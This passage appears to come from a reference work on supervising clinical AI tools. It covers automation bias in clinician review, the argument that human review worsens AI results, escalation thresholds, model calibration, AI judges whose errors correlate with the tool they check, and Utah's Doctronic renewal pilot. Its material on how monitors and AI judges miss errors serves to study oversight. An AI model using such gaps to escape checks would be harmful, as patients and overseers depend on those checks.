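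Reading time also limits how carefully clinicians can check drafts. At 240 words a minute, an average GPT-4 draft in Chen and colleagues' study would take about 42 seconds to read. Fifty drafts would take 35 minutes, not counting the time needed to read the patients' messages and records, so a clinician with half an hour for that inbox would have to skim.

Checking afterwards doesn't remove this pressure. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a Chinese blood diseases hospital where patients asked a chatbot about their illness and nurses later reviewed the conversations and corrected errors. The nurses no longer had to answer the same questions repeatedly, but reviewing was extra work, and one pointed out that patients might keep inaccurate information if nurses forgot to check. A junior nurse said she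 needed more professional knowledge to judge whether the answers were right, which suggests that the inexperienced staff who may need a chatbot's help most are also less able to tell when it is wrong.

### What faulty advice does in a randomised trial

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. The 44 physicians, in Pakistan, had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

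Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice also made physicians 18.3 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first.

The training didn't fully protect the physicians from faulty advice, though without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped. The 14-point gap also doesn't measure how much worse doctors do with a faulty AI than with none. The comparison group had correct advice, which presumably raised its scores and widened the gap. But the group given faulty advice also received correct advice in three of its six cases, so if the scores average all six, the loss in the three faulty ones was probably larger than 14 points.

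Diagnosing a written case with optional advice is also a different task from approving a message. The physicians in Pakistan had to produce their own answer, and many clinicians would find it even easier to accept a reply that needs only a click.

### Would the AI do better alone?

If reviewers miss most errors and sometimes make good answers worse, removing the reviewers might help patients. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued this in a *JAMA* essay in August, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They claim that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, having a doctor correct the AI will probably make the results worse.

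The essay's main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where the people were better than the AI, but made them significantly worse where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay gives two reasons. People, especially experts, tend to override advice from an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. They may also lose skills they no longer practise, as has happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

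Some simple arithmetic shows why review gets harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer fixes a third of the AI's errors, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but also turns some right answers into wrong ones. If all errors are equally bad, review helps only if the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil. For 10,000 answers, the numbers are:

| AI's error rate | Errors | Errors the reviewer fixes | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before review does net harm |
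|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 333 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 33 | 0.34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 0.03% |

A reviewer who wrongly changes one correct answer in 100 would improve the first system but make the other two worse. In the g-AMIE trial, raters thought that reviewers had worsened the list of diagnoses more often than they had improved it.

Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of the virtual clinic Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The essay concedes that most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated cases and that language models are still unpredictable in some circumstances.

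How doctors and AI work together also affects the result. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians using a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. Some of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that compares its analysis with the doctor's and points out disagreements. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested it with 70 physicians on the same written cases. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly better than physicians using it.

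So the doctors no longer made the AI's performance measurably worse, but they didn't measurably improve it either. A trial of treatment and testing decisions, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that physicians with GPT-4 did significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. This shows that AI can help doctors manage patients, but not that doctors can improve an AI's answers.

The best reply to Emanuel and his co-authors is that written cases take away the reviewer's main advantage, which is information the AI lacks. The doctor and the AI read the same text in a vignette, but in a clinic the doctor may know that this patient never complains, or can phone her and ask how quickly the headache came on. A language model that reasoned better than the doctor could still give worse advice without that information.

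Reviewers do well when they know something about the case that the AI doesn't. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check their own notes were in the room and can compare the text with what they remember. A doctor covering a colleague's inbox has only the message and the record, and if the AI has read both, the doctor may have little to add except a different opinion.

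The kind of error a reviewer fixes also matters. Suppose a reviewer sends ten patients to hospital needlessly for each bleed they catch. Their changes are then wrong ten times out of 11, and the AI would have been more accurate without them. But if a missed bleed is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, the reviewer has prevented far more harm than they caused. Many of these trials measure average accuracy, which doesn't reflect this difference in harm.

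The objection is therefore strongest for tasks where the AI has all the relevant information and most errors are about equally serious. Adjusting insulin doses from home glucose readings may be close to such a task. The essay cites a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The objection is much weaker for a message such as "I still have that headache", which may leave out the most important fact.

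### Which remedies work?

Making clinicians form their own view first, to keep them from anchoring on a draft, didn't raise scores when Everett and colleagues tested it. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about as well overall as those who gave their own first (3.0 points higher, confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

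But the AI in that trial was usually right, so physicians gained by relying on it. The trial therefore shows that forming a view first may have a drawback when the AI is good. Because the researchers didn't plant any errors, it doesn't show how well forming a view first serves its purpose of protecting patients from the AI's mistakes.

It also showed that the AI often repeated the physician's suggestions if it received them before answering. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's suggestions 48% of the time when it had been given them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. To get two independent opinions, a service should have the AI write its answer before it receives the clinician's.

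Before seeing the draft reply to a patient's message, the clinician could choose between "today", "this week" and "no visit needed". This would take a few seconds, whereas writing a full reply first would make the draft unnecessary. It would also target mistakes about urgency, which caused most of the harm in Chen and colleagues' drafts.

Warnings about doubtful answers have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different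 families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain is useful, but it could be much smaller in practice. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted, but miss one that ChatGPT makes on its own because they tend to make the same mistake. The physician would then see a green light next to a wrong answer and could become even less careful. The trial also tested only ratings of whole recommendations, so it doesn't show whether highlighting individual sentences would work. Highlighting couldn't mark a question or warning that the draft left out, though a low rating for the whole draft might prompt the clinician to look for one.

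Planting test errors could help offset the rarity of real ones. A clinic would occasionally add a faulty draft to the inbox, block it if the clinician pressed send, and tell the clinician straight away. Clinicians would then find errors more often and learn which kinds they tend to miss. The clinic could also estimate the share of errors its clinicians catch, which it can't learn from edit counts. A good estimate would require many test drafts. If clinicians caught one in three, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way with 20 drafts and about 7 with 200. Too many tests could annoy clinicians or teach them to spot the tests, so the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including omissions.

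A cap on caseload would directly reduce the time pressure. If it takes two minutes to properly check a message, its draft reply and the relevant record, a clinician can check 30 drafts in an hour. A clinician expected to approve 100 can't check them all properly. Two minutes is an assumption, and each clinic would have to measure its own figure. A cap alone won't make clinicians attentive, since they can approve drafts carelessly even when they have few to review. Some patients would also wait longer unless the clinic hired more staff or sent fewer outputs for review.

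Clinics could first cut unnecessary reading. The New York system could have stopped drafting replies to messages that didn't need one. Shorter drafts would also help, since the oncologists in Boston used only 34 words when they wrote replies themselves.

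## How does a tool know when to hand a case to a human?

To send fewer outputs for review, a clinic needs a way to identify the ones that require it. Under escalation, the tool or the rules around it select those outputs.

### What can trigger a hand-over

The simplest trigger is a fixed list of warning signs. If the woman with the headache types that the pain reached full force within a minute, a rule can send her case to a human regardless of the language model's assessment. Mayo Clinic's assistant for surgical patients, AIVA, answers from approved educational material and escalates predefined red-flag symptoms, according to *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026).

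Clinicians can read, debate and test a rule before it is used with patients. Normal blood results wouldn't affect a rule that shows a crisis line whenever somebody mentions an overdose, though they did affect ChatGPT Health's banner. But a rule can't catch dangers that aren't on its list, and it may not match a patient's own words. For example, a rule that looks for the word "sudden" would miss a patient who says of a sudden headache, "It was like being hit with a bat."

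A tool can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right and hand the case to a human if the estimate falls below a cut-off. Or a second model can check the conversation for problems, as g-AMIE's checking agent did when it looked for individualized advice.

Finally, the patient can ask for a person. This trigger requires no medical knowledge from the software, and it covers things the software can't measure, such as a feeling that this headache is unlike any she has had. The service shouldn't make her justify the request, because assessing her reasons would be another judgement about urgency. But a patient whom the tool has just reassured probably won't ask, and people in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was.

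A service can use all of these triggers and hand a case over if any one of them fires. That catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. If three triggers each fire wrongly in 4% of safe conversations, independently of each other, together they flag about 11.5% of safe conversations (1 − 0.96³).

### Answering only above a threshold

Selective prediction means answering only when the software's confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the software answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers selective risk if the software is less confident when it is wrong. The idea is older than language models, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

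*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a model's error rates on a task that involves interpreting medical evidence, not answering patients. The model got 7.3% of all 1,218 answers wrong. Among its most confident 80% of answers, 2.6% were wrong, and among the most confident 35%, none were. Withholding the 243 least confident answers removed about 64 errors, but removing the remaining 25 meant withholding another 548.

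Keeping a tool's error rate very low can mean handing most cases to a human. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a system's first-choice drug matched the reference answer 97% of the time when the system was most confident, but it was that confident in only 14% of cases.

A service can choose the threshold using a sample of cases whose right answers it knows. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one method, which calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the answers given at each possible threshold. It then picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this limit below the target. The method only works if future cases resemble those in the sample, so a threshold set on exam questions may not hold for real patients' messages.

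Basic selective prediction also counts all errors equally. Suppose the tool is 97% confident that the woman has a tension headache and gives a 3% chance of a bleed. A 95% confidence threshold would let the tool answer, but a 3% chance of a bleed is three times the 1% threshold for acting in the earlier example. A tool that judges urgency therefore needs a threshold for the probability of something dangerous, as well as one for confidence in its answer.

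Learning to defer adds the human to the calculation. The tool hands a case over when

P(clinician is wrong) < P(tool is wrong).

A confidence threshold can assign a case to the less reliable judge because it doesn't account for the clinician's chance of error. If the tool has a 30% chance of misjudging a vaguely described rash and a nurse reading the same description has a 35% chance, an 85% threshold would hand the case to the nurse, who would do slightly worse. If the tool has a 10% chance of getting a dose wrong and a pharmacist has a 2% chance, the same threshold would let the tool answer, although the pharmacist is much more reliable. When some errors do more harm than others, the comparison between tool and clinician should use expected harm and include the clinician's time. This is the earlier formula for prior review, applied to one case instead of a whole kind of output.

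This approach has worked in medical imaging. CoDoC, a 2023 system cited in *MPD²-Router* (2026), chose between an AI model and the usual clinical process in screening, and improved accuracy while reducing workload. But developers need cases that both the AI and a clinician have judged, as *L2D-Clinical* (2026) points out. Few clinics probably have thousands of patient conversations that software and a nurse assessed separately, with a record of what happened to the patient. Developers would also need the error rate of clinicians working under normal time pressure. A tool that assumed reviewers were careful would hand over too many cases if they actually missed two thirds of errors, as physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

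### Does a model's confidence track its accuracy?

The better models' confidence is fairly accurate on exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from 20 medical specialties. Each model rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but a gap of 9 points, because it was overconfident.

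The gap also varied between specialties, from 4 points for skin conditions to 14 for social and preventive medicine. A single threshold would therefore let more errors through in some specialties than in others.

Confidence ratings are useful for escalation only if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A small gap between average confidence and accuracy doesn't guarantee this. A model that was right 83% of the time and rated every answer at 83% would have no gap, but its ratings wouldn't help anybody decide which answers to check. A clinic can raise its threshold if the ratings are all too high, but that won't correct ratings that are in the wrong order.

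In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested how a model behaves when it should hold back. They asked 500 exam questions in the normal way, then replaced the right answer option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows three of their five models.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, normal questions | 82.8% | 78.4% | 49.8% |
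| Average confidence, normal questions | 80.9% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Chose "insufficient information" once the right answer was gone | 19.2% | 38.2% | 23.8% |
| Gave a wrong answer with over 80% confidence | 18.6% | 42.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 had the most accurate confidence on normal questions, but when it should have declined to answer, it did so less often than three of the other four models. Still, 77% of its wrong answers in the altered test came with confidence of 80% or less, so withholding answers at or below that level would have stopped most of its errors. This would also have stopped many right answers, since GPT-5's confidence averaged only about 81% on normal questions. A service should therefore set the threshold itself instead of relying on the model to decline.

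The altered test is a little unfair because the question still contained the information needed to answer it. A model that had worked out the right answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" and pick the nearest option. But other studies also find that models tend not to abstain. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, used a similar test with an "I abstain" option and found that models almost never chose it.

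A model's confidence can also be reasonable on average but unreliable for one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was generally underconfident, with confidence of 75–85% in conditions where it was always right. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, its confidence was still 73%, although it was right in only 4 of 9 trials. Nine trials is a very small sample, but a hand-over would help most in this kind of case.

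Models may also hand over the wrong cases. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra 200 partial or complete descriptions of invented patients. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases, so a service's choice of model may largely determine which patients reach a human.

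Yang and Wu also tested Qwen when it could only decide or abstain, and it made 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask or defer, it avoided 14 of those errors but lost 43 of the right diagnoses, and it made some new right and wrong diagnoses in other cases. In total, right diagnoses fell from 105 to 78, while wrong ones fell only from 32 to 30. The share of its diagnoses that were wrong rose from 23% to 28%, even though a clinician would have had more cases to handle.

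### Reviewing 10,000 conversations a day

Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day, and 1% of them are emergencies. Its triggers have 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. They flag 95 of the 100 emergencies and miss 5. They also flag 10% of the other 9,900 conversations, or 990. Clinicians have 1,085 conversations to review, of which fewer than one in 11 is an emergency. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 90 hours a day, or the full shifts of 11 or 12 people.

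The service can change the threshold at which it hands a case over. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the sensitivities and specificities in the other two rows are invented.

| Risk needed for a hand-over | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Emergencies missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 85% | 97% | 382 | 15 | 32 hours |
| As above | 95% | 90% | 1,085 | 5 | 90 hours |
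| Lower | 99% | 75% | 2,574 | 1 | 215 hours |

Moving from the top row to the middle row flags ten more emergencies and takes about 59 more hours, or 6 hours per additional emergency. Moving from the middle row to the bottom row flags four more and takes another 124 hours, or 31 hours per additional emergency.

Thirty-one hours of a clinician's time may still be worthwhile, because the earlier example put the harm from a missed emergency at 5,940 minutes, or 99 hours. If reviewers recognise 60% of the emergencies they see, each extra one they catch takes about 52 hours, which is still less than 99. This comparison leaves out the harm from needless visits and from delay, and it assumes that reviewers stay equally alert when only 4% of the cases they see are real emergencies, which is doubtful.

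Making the triggers more accurate would save reviewers more work than moving the threshold. If specificity rose from 90% to 95% with no loss of sensitivity, reviewers would have 590 cases instead of 1,085, and the triggers would still miss five emergencies.

### AI judges as a first filter

One way to reduce this workload is to have another model read the conversations first. Collaco and colleagues tested such a judge on 1,285 real exchanges between 112 patients and AIVA. At least two physicians had already assessed each exchange, and found 357 answers faulty. The judge flagged 322 of these and passed 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 acceptable answers. In this reference's terms, its sensitivity was 90.2% and its specificity 94.6%. (The study itself counts a correct answer as the positive result, so it gives these two figures the other way round.)

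If physicians had read only the exchanges the judge flagged, they would have read 372 instead of 1,285, and 87% of the flagged exchanges were faulty. That share is higher than most filters reach, partly because more than a quarter of AIVA's answers were faulty. If only 1% had been faulty, the same judge would flag about 620 of every 10,000 answers, and about 90 of those 620 would be faulty.

The faults in the 35 faulty answers that the judge passed may have been trivial or dangerous, since "faulty" included answers that were merely incomplete. The judge also flagged 50 acceptable answers, 10 of them because AIVA had sent the patient to emergency services without addressing the specific concern. A service that let the judge block such answers would delay advice to seek emergency care.

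Adding a second model helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model misses five emergencies a day and the second catches 90% of emergencies. If their errors are unrelated, both would miss the same emergency once every two days on average. But if three of the five cases each day mislead both models, they would both miss three a day.

AIVA and its judge both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and have access to overlapping clinical material. Collaco and colleagues warn that this may have led to shared errors. The 90.2% already accounts for some of these errors, because they measured it on AIVA's own faults, but it can't include faults that the physicians missed too.

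Using several judges doesn't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

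At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Choosing a checker from another developer should help somewhat, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more between models that share a developer or a base architecture. But it also found more overlap between accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The most accurate checker may therefore make more of the same mistakes as the tool than a weaker one would. A simple rule that compares a dose with the maximum for that drug is much cruder than a language model, but there is little reason to expect it to fail in the same cases.

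### What every trigger can miss

A tool can escalate a case only if it detects a reason to. Suppose the woman with the headache has a bleed but doesn't say how quickly the pain came on. The rule about sudden headaches doesn't fire. The language model gives a plausible explanation with high confidence, and the second model produces the same answer from the same transcript. This can happen even when both models reason well. Three triggers protect her no better than one here, because they all rely on the same incomplete account.

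Models seem to lose little confidence when facts are missing, though they should lose more. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed the key details from medical exam questions. This raised the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a thoughtful clinician would ask for more information about an unfamiliar kind of patient, but that the model would not.

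The 95% sensitivity in the worked example is therefore probably an overestimate for real patients if the service measured it on complete descriptions. If 20 of the 100 patients with emergencies never mention the fact that would have triggered a flag, the tool flags 95% of the other 80, or 76, and misses 24 of the 100. Lowering the threshold may not help those 20 much, because their conversations look like thousands of harmless ones.

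Models can also give too little weight to facts that the patient does mention. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, by showing them conversations between triage nurses and patients a few turns at a time. The models mostly based their judgement on the opening complaint, and every model under-triaged the most urgent cases.

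In one test, the models and three clinicians could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level of urgency. The clinicians waited longer, and their agreement with the correct levels was between 0.89 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.30. Another language model wrote the conversations, so the scores may not apply to real patients.

But the models had picked up the later facts. When Srirag and colleagues asked Claude and GPT to list the warning signs in the rest of the conversation, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent of the simulated cases. This suggests using the language model to pick out the warning signs and a fixed rule to decide what to do about them. The rule couldn't be triggered by just any warning sign, because even the mildest cases contained an average of 1.8.

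A rule can also require the tool to hand over a case when an answer is missing. For example, before telling anybody with a headache to stay at home, the tool could be required to ask how fast the pain came on, and to hand the case over if the patient doesn't say. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, similarly want systems to identify missing data that requires a clinician's review. A short list of compulsory questions seems safer than letting the model choose what to ask. In Yang and Wu's test, Qwen reached the right diagnosis 44% of the time after a question it had chosen and 38% after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when Qwen had all the available facts, it asked for more in half of the cases.

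Checking a sample of unflagged conversations would reveal little about what the triggers miss. In the worked example, five of the 8,915 unflagged conversations each day are emergencies. A clinician who read 100 of them a day would find an emergency about once every 18 days, and might not recognise it because the transcript lacks the crucial fact. The service would learn more by asking patients the next day how they are, or by checking which of them went to hospital.

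### What a hand-over must include

A correct flag doesn't help a patient until somebody acts on it. A tool that tells her to "speak to a healthcare professional" hasn't handed over her case, because she still has to find one. Such vague advice can also replace the firm instruction she needs. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician read one model's hedged reply as deferring the decision and noted that the case called for an urgent recommendation.

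A person must be available to take the case. The 1,085 flagged conversations would keep 3.8 reviewers busy around the clock, but a service that staffs for this average workload will keep patients waiting, because cases don't arrive at regular intervals. If cases arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 19 minutes with four reviewers and 2 minutes with five. The wait will be longer at busy times of day.

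Each hand-over also needs a time limit that depends on what could go wrong while the patient waits. A question about a mild side effect can perhaps wait until the evening, but emergency advice about a possible bleed shouldn't wait even 19 minutes for someone to open the file.

The clinician needs a short summary with the reason the tool handed the case over, what the patient said in her own words, what the tool has told her, and which important questions she hasn't answered. It should also give her phone number and location, in case she needs an ambulance. The full transcript should be available, but a clinician who has to read all of it first will take longer to reach the patient.

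Finally, the service has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. The safe default is usually the more cautious advice. For example, if no clinician has responded about a worrying headache within ten minutes, the tool should tell the patient to go to the emergency department. The cautious choice is harder to identify with medicines. Continuing an antidepressant until somebody calls is usually safer than stopping it suddenly, but continuing an antibiotic that has caused facial swelling could be fatal. Clinicians should therefore write the defaults in advance for each kind of case.

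The patient should know the time limit too, and which symptoms mean she shouldn't wait for the call. The case should stay open until a named clinician accepts it, because otherwise the software may record a successful hand-over while the patient is still waiting for a clinician.

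## Can prescriptions be renewed without a doctor checking each one?

Utah and the company Doctronic plan to let software renew most prescriptions by itself and send only the doubtful ones to a doctor. In August 2026, seven months after the public launch, a physician still had to approve every renewal. So far, the pilot provides evidence about how often doctors agree with the software, but almost none about how patients fare when no doctor checks the renewal first.

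### What the software may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets Doctronic's software authorise renewals for Utah residents. The permission lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Doctronic, a New York start-up, already ran a free health chatbot and sold video visits with doctors for $39. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action over the software's lack of a medical licence. Federal law doesn't allow AI prescribing either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

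The agreement lists 192 drugs. Many treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but the list also includes vitamin C and several blood thinners, so the harm from a wrong renewal could range from nothing to a fatal bleed. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the company left out injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

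### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A renewal has six steps:

1. Identity. The patient opens a free account, and an outside company verifies who they are.
2. Prescription. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. Dispensing history. The software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
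4. Interview. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
5. Decision. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.
6. Pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

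Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The list includes combined contraceptive pills, so the woman with the headache could ask Doctronic to renew hers. The pharmacy records would confirm that she takes the pill, but they wouldn't show the zigzag lights that make it dangerous for her. The software would have to ask about those. The agreement sets topics for the interview but not the questions for each drug, so whether she gets a safe answer depends on how well the software's questions cover "side effects" and "new illnesses". A physician who reviewed the case afterwards would work from the same answers.

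The second step also has a gap. If the software can't read the label or match the name, it shows the patient an apology and an email address for technical support. That may be fine for someone with a month of tablets left, but a person who has run out of a heart medicine needs a clinician or a pharmacist.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
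| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In this reference's terms, the pilot moves from prior review to retrospective review and then to sampling. Escalation continues throughout.

The agreement requires prior review only for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", regardless of which drug they take. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying Politico, instead said that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. That would mean 2,250 checks, because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes.

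Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August that the company would check a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that phase. Switching to a sample would require the Office's director to amend the plan in writing.

The agreement is vaguer about what the software must achieve to move on. It lists measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state has since said that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins. Verily, by contrast, set its limits before testing its assistant.

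### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

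Here are the same results as counts:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renewal recommended, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalated, physician found this appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated, physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is flattering because, as Fierce Healthcare describes the process, a second physician saw only the renewals that the first hadn't approved. The second review could therefore only raise the rate of agreement. If second physicians had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, the same share as the first physicians questioned, another 59 would have been in doubt. Only 596 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 83%, would then have had two approvals.

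Fierce Healthcare attributes the disagreements to expected variation between reviewers, which probably explains only part of them. If the first physicians' doubts had been random, the second physicians should have approved about 91% of the disputed renewals, the same share that the first physicians approved overall. The second physicians approved about two thirds, which suggests that some of the disputed cases were more doubtful than other renewals.

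The counts also give a rough estimate of how well the software chooses which requests to escalate. The first physician questioned the renewal or found the escalation appropriate in 258 of the 1,000 requests. If all 258 needed a doctor, the software escalated 193 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If only the 22 renewals that neither physician approved count as misses, sensitivity rises to 90%. Without prior review, between about 10% and 25% of the requests that needed a doctor would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

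Most of those patients would probably not have been harmed, since a blood test that a physician wants to see may turn out to be normal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, says that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office, but a physician had approved every renewal up to then, so this is weak evidence about how the software would do alone. The report also says that outside testers who tried to defeat the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

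Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement figures, which come from what Fierce Healthcare calls a small sample. These physicians have a reason to want the pilot to succeed, and even reviewers with no stake in the outcome can miss a lot, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation did. The state has started an independent review, which will be more useful if the reviewers can see patients' medical records as well as what the software collected.

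The results are still better evidence than Doctronic had at the start. Its proposal to the state relied on a study in which the software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that critics pointed out the finding wasn't peer-reviewed. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors, and its cases were urgent-care consultations, not renewals, for which the comparable figure is the 91%.

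### What can 250 reviews establish?

If phase one ends without a serious error, the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that result is 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 1.2%, by the method used earlier for AMIE's 98 conversations. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The table gives the same calculation for the later phases, and the chance of seeing at least one serious error if the true rate is one in 1,000. It assumes one renewal per patient and reviewers who recognise every serious error they see.

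| Stage | Renewals reviewed | Upper 95% bound if none has a serious error | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| Phase two | 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| Phase three, 10% of 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| Phase three, 5% of 10,000 | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |

An error rate of one in 1,000 would therefore most likely go unnoticed in phase one. If reviewers recognise only a third of the serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate in phase one is about 3.6% instead of 1.2%.

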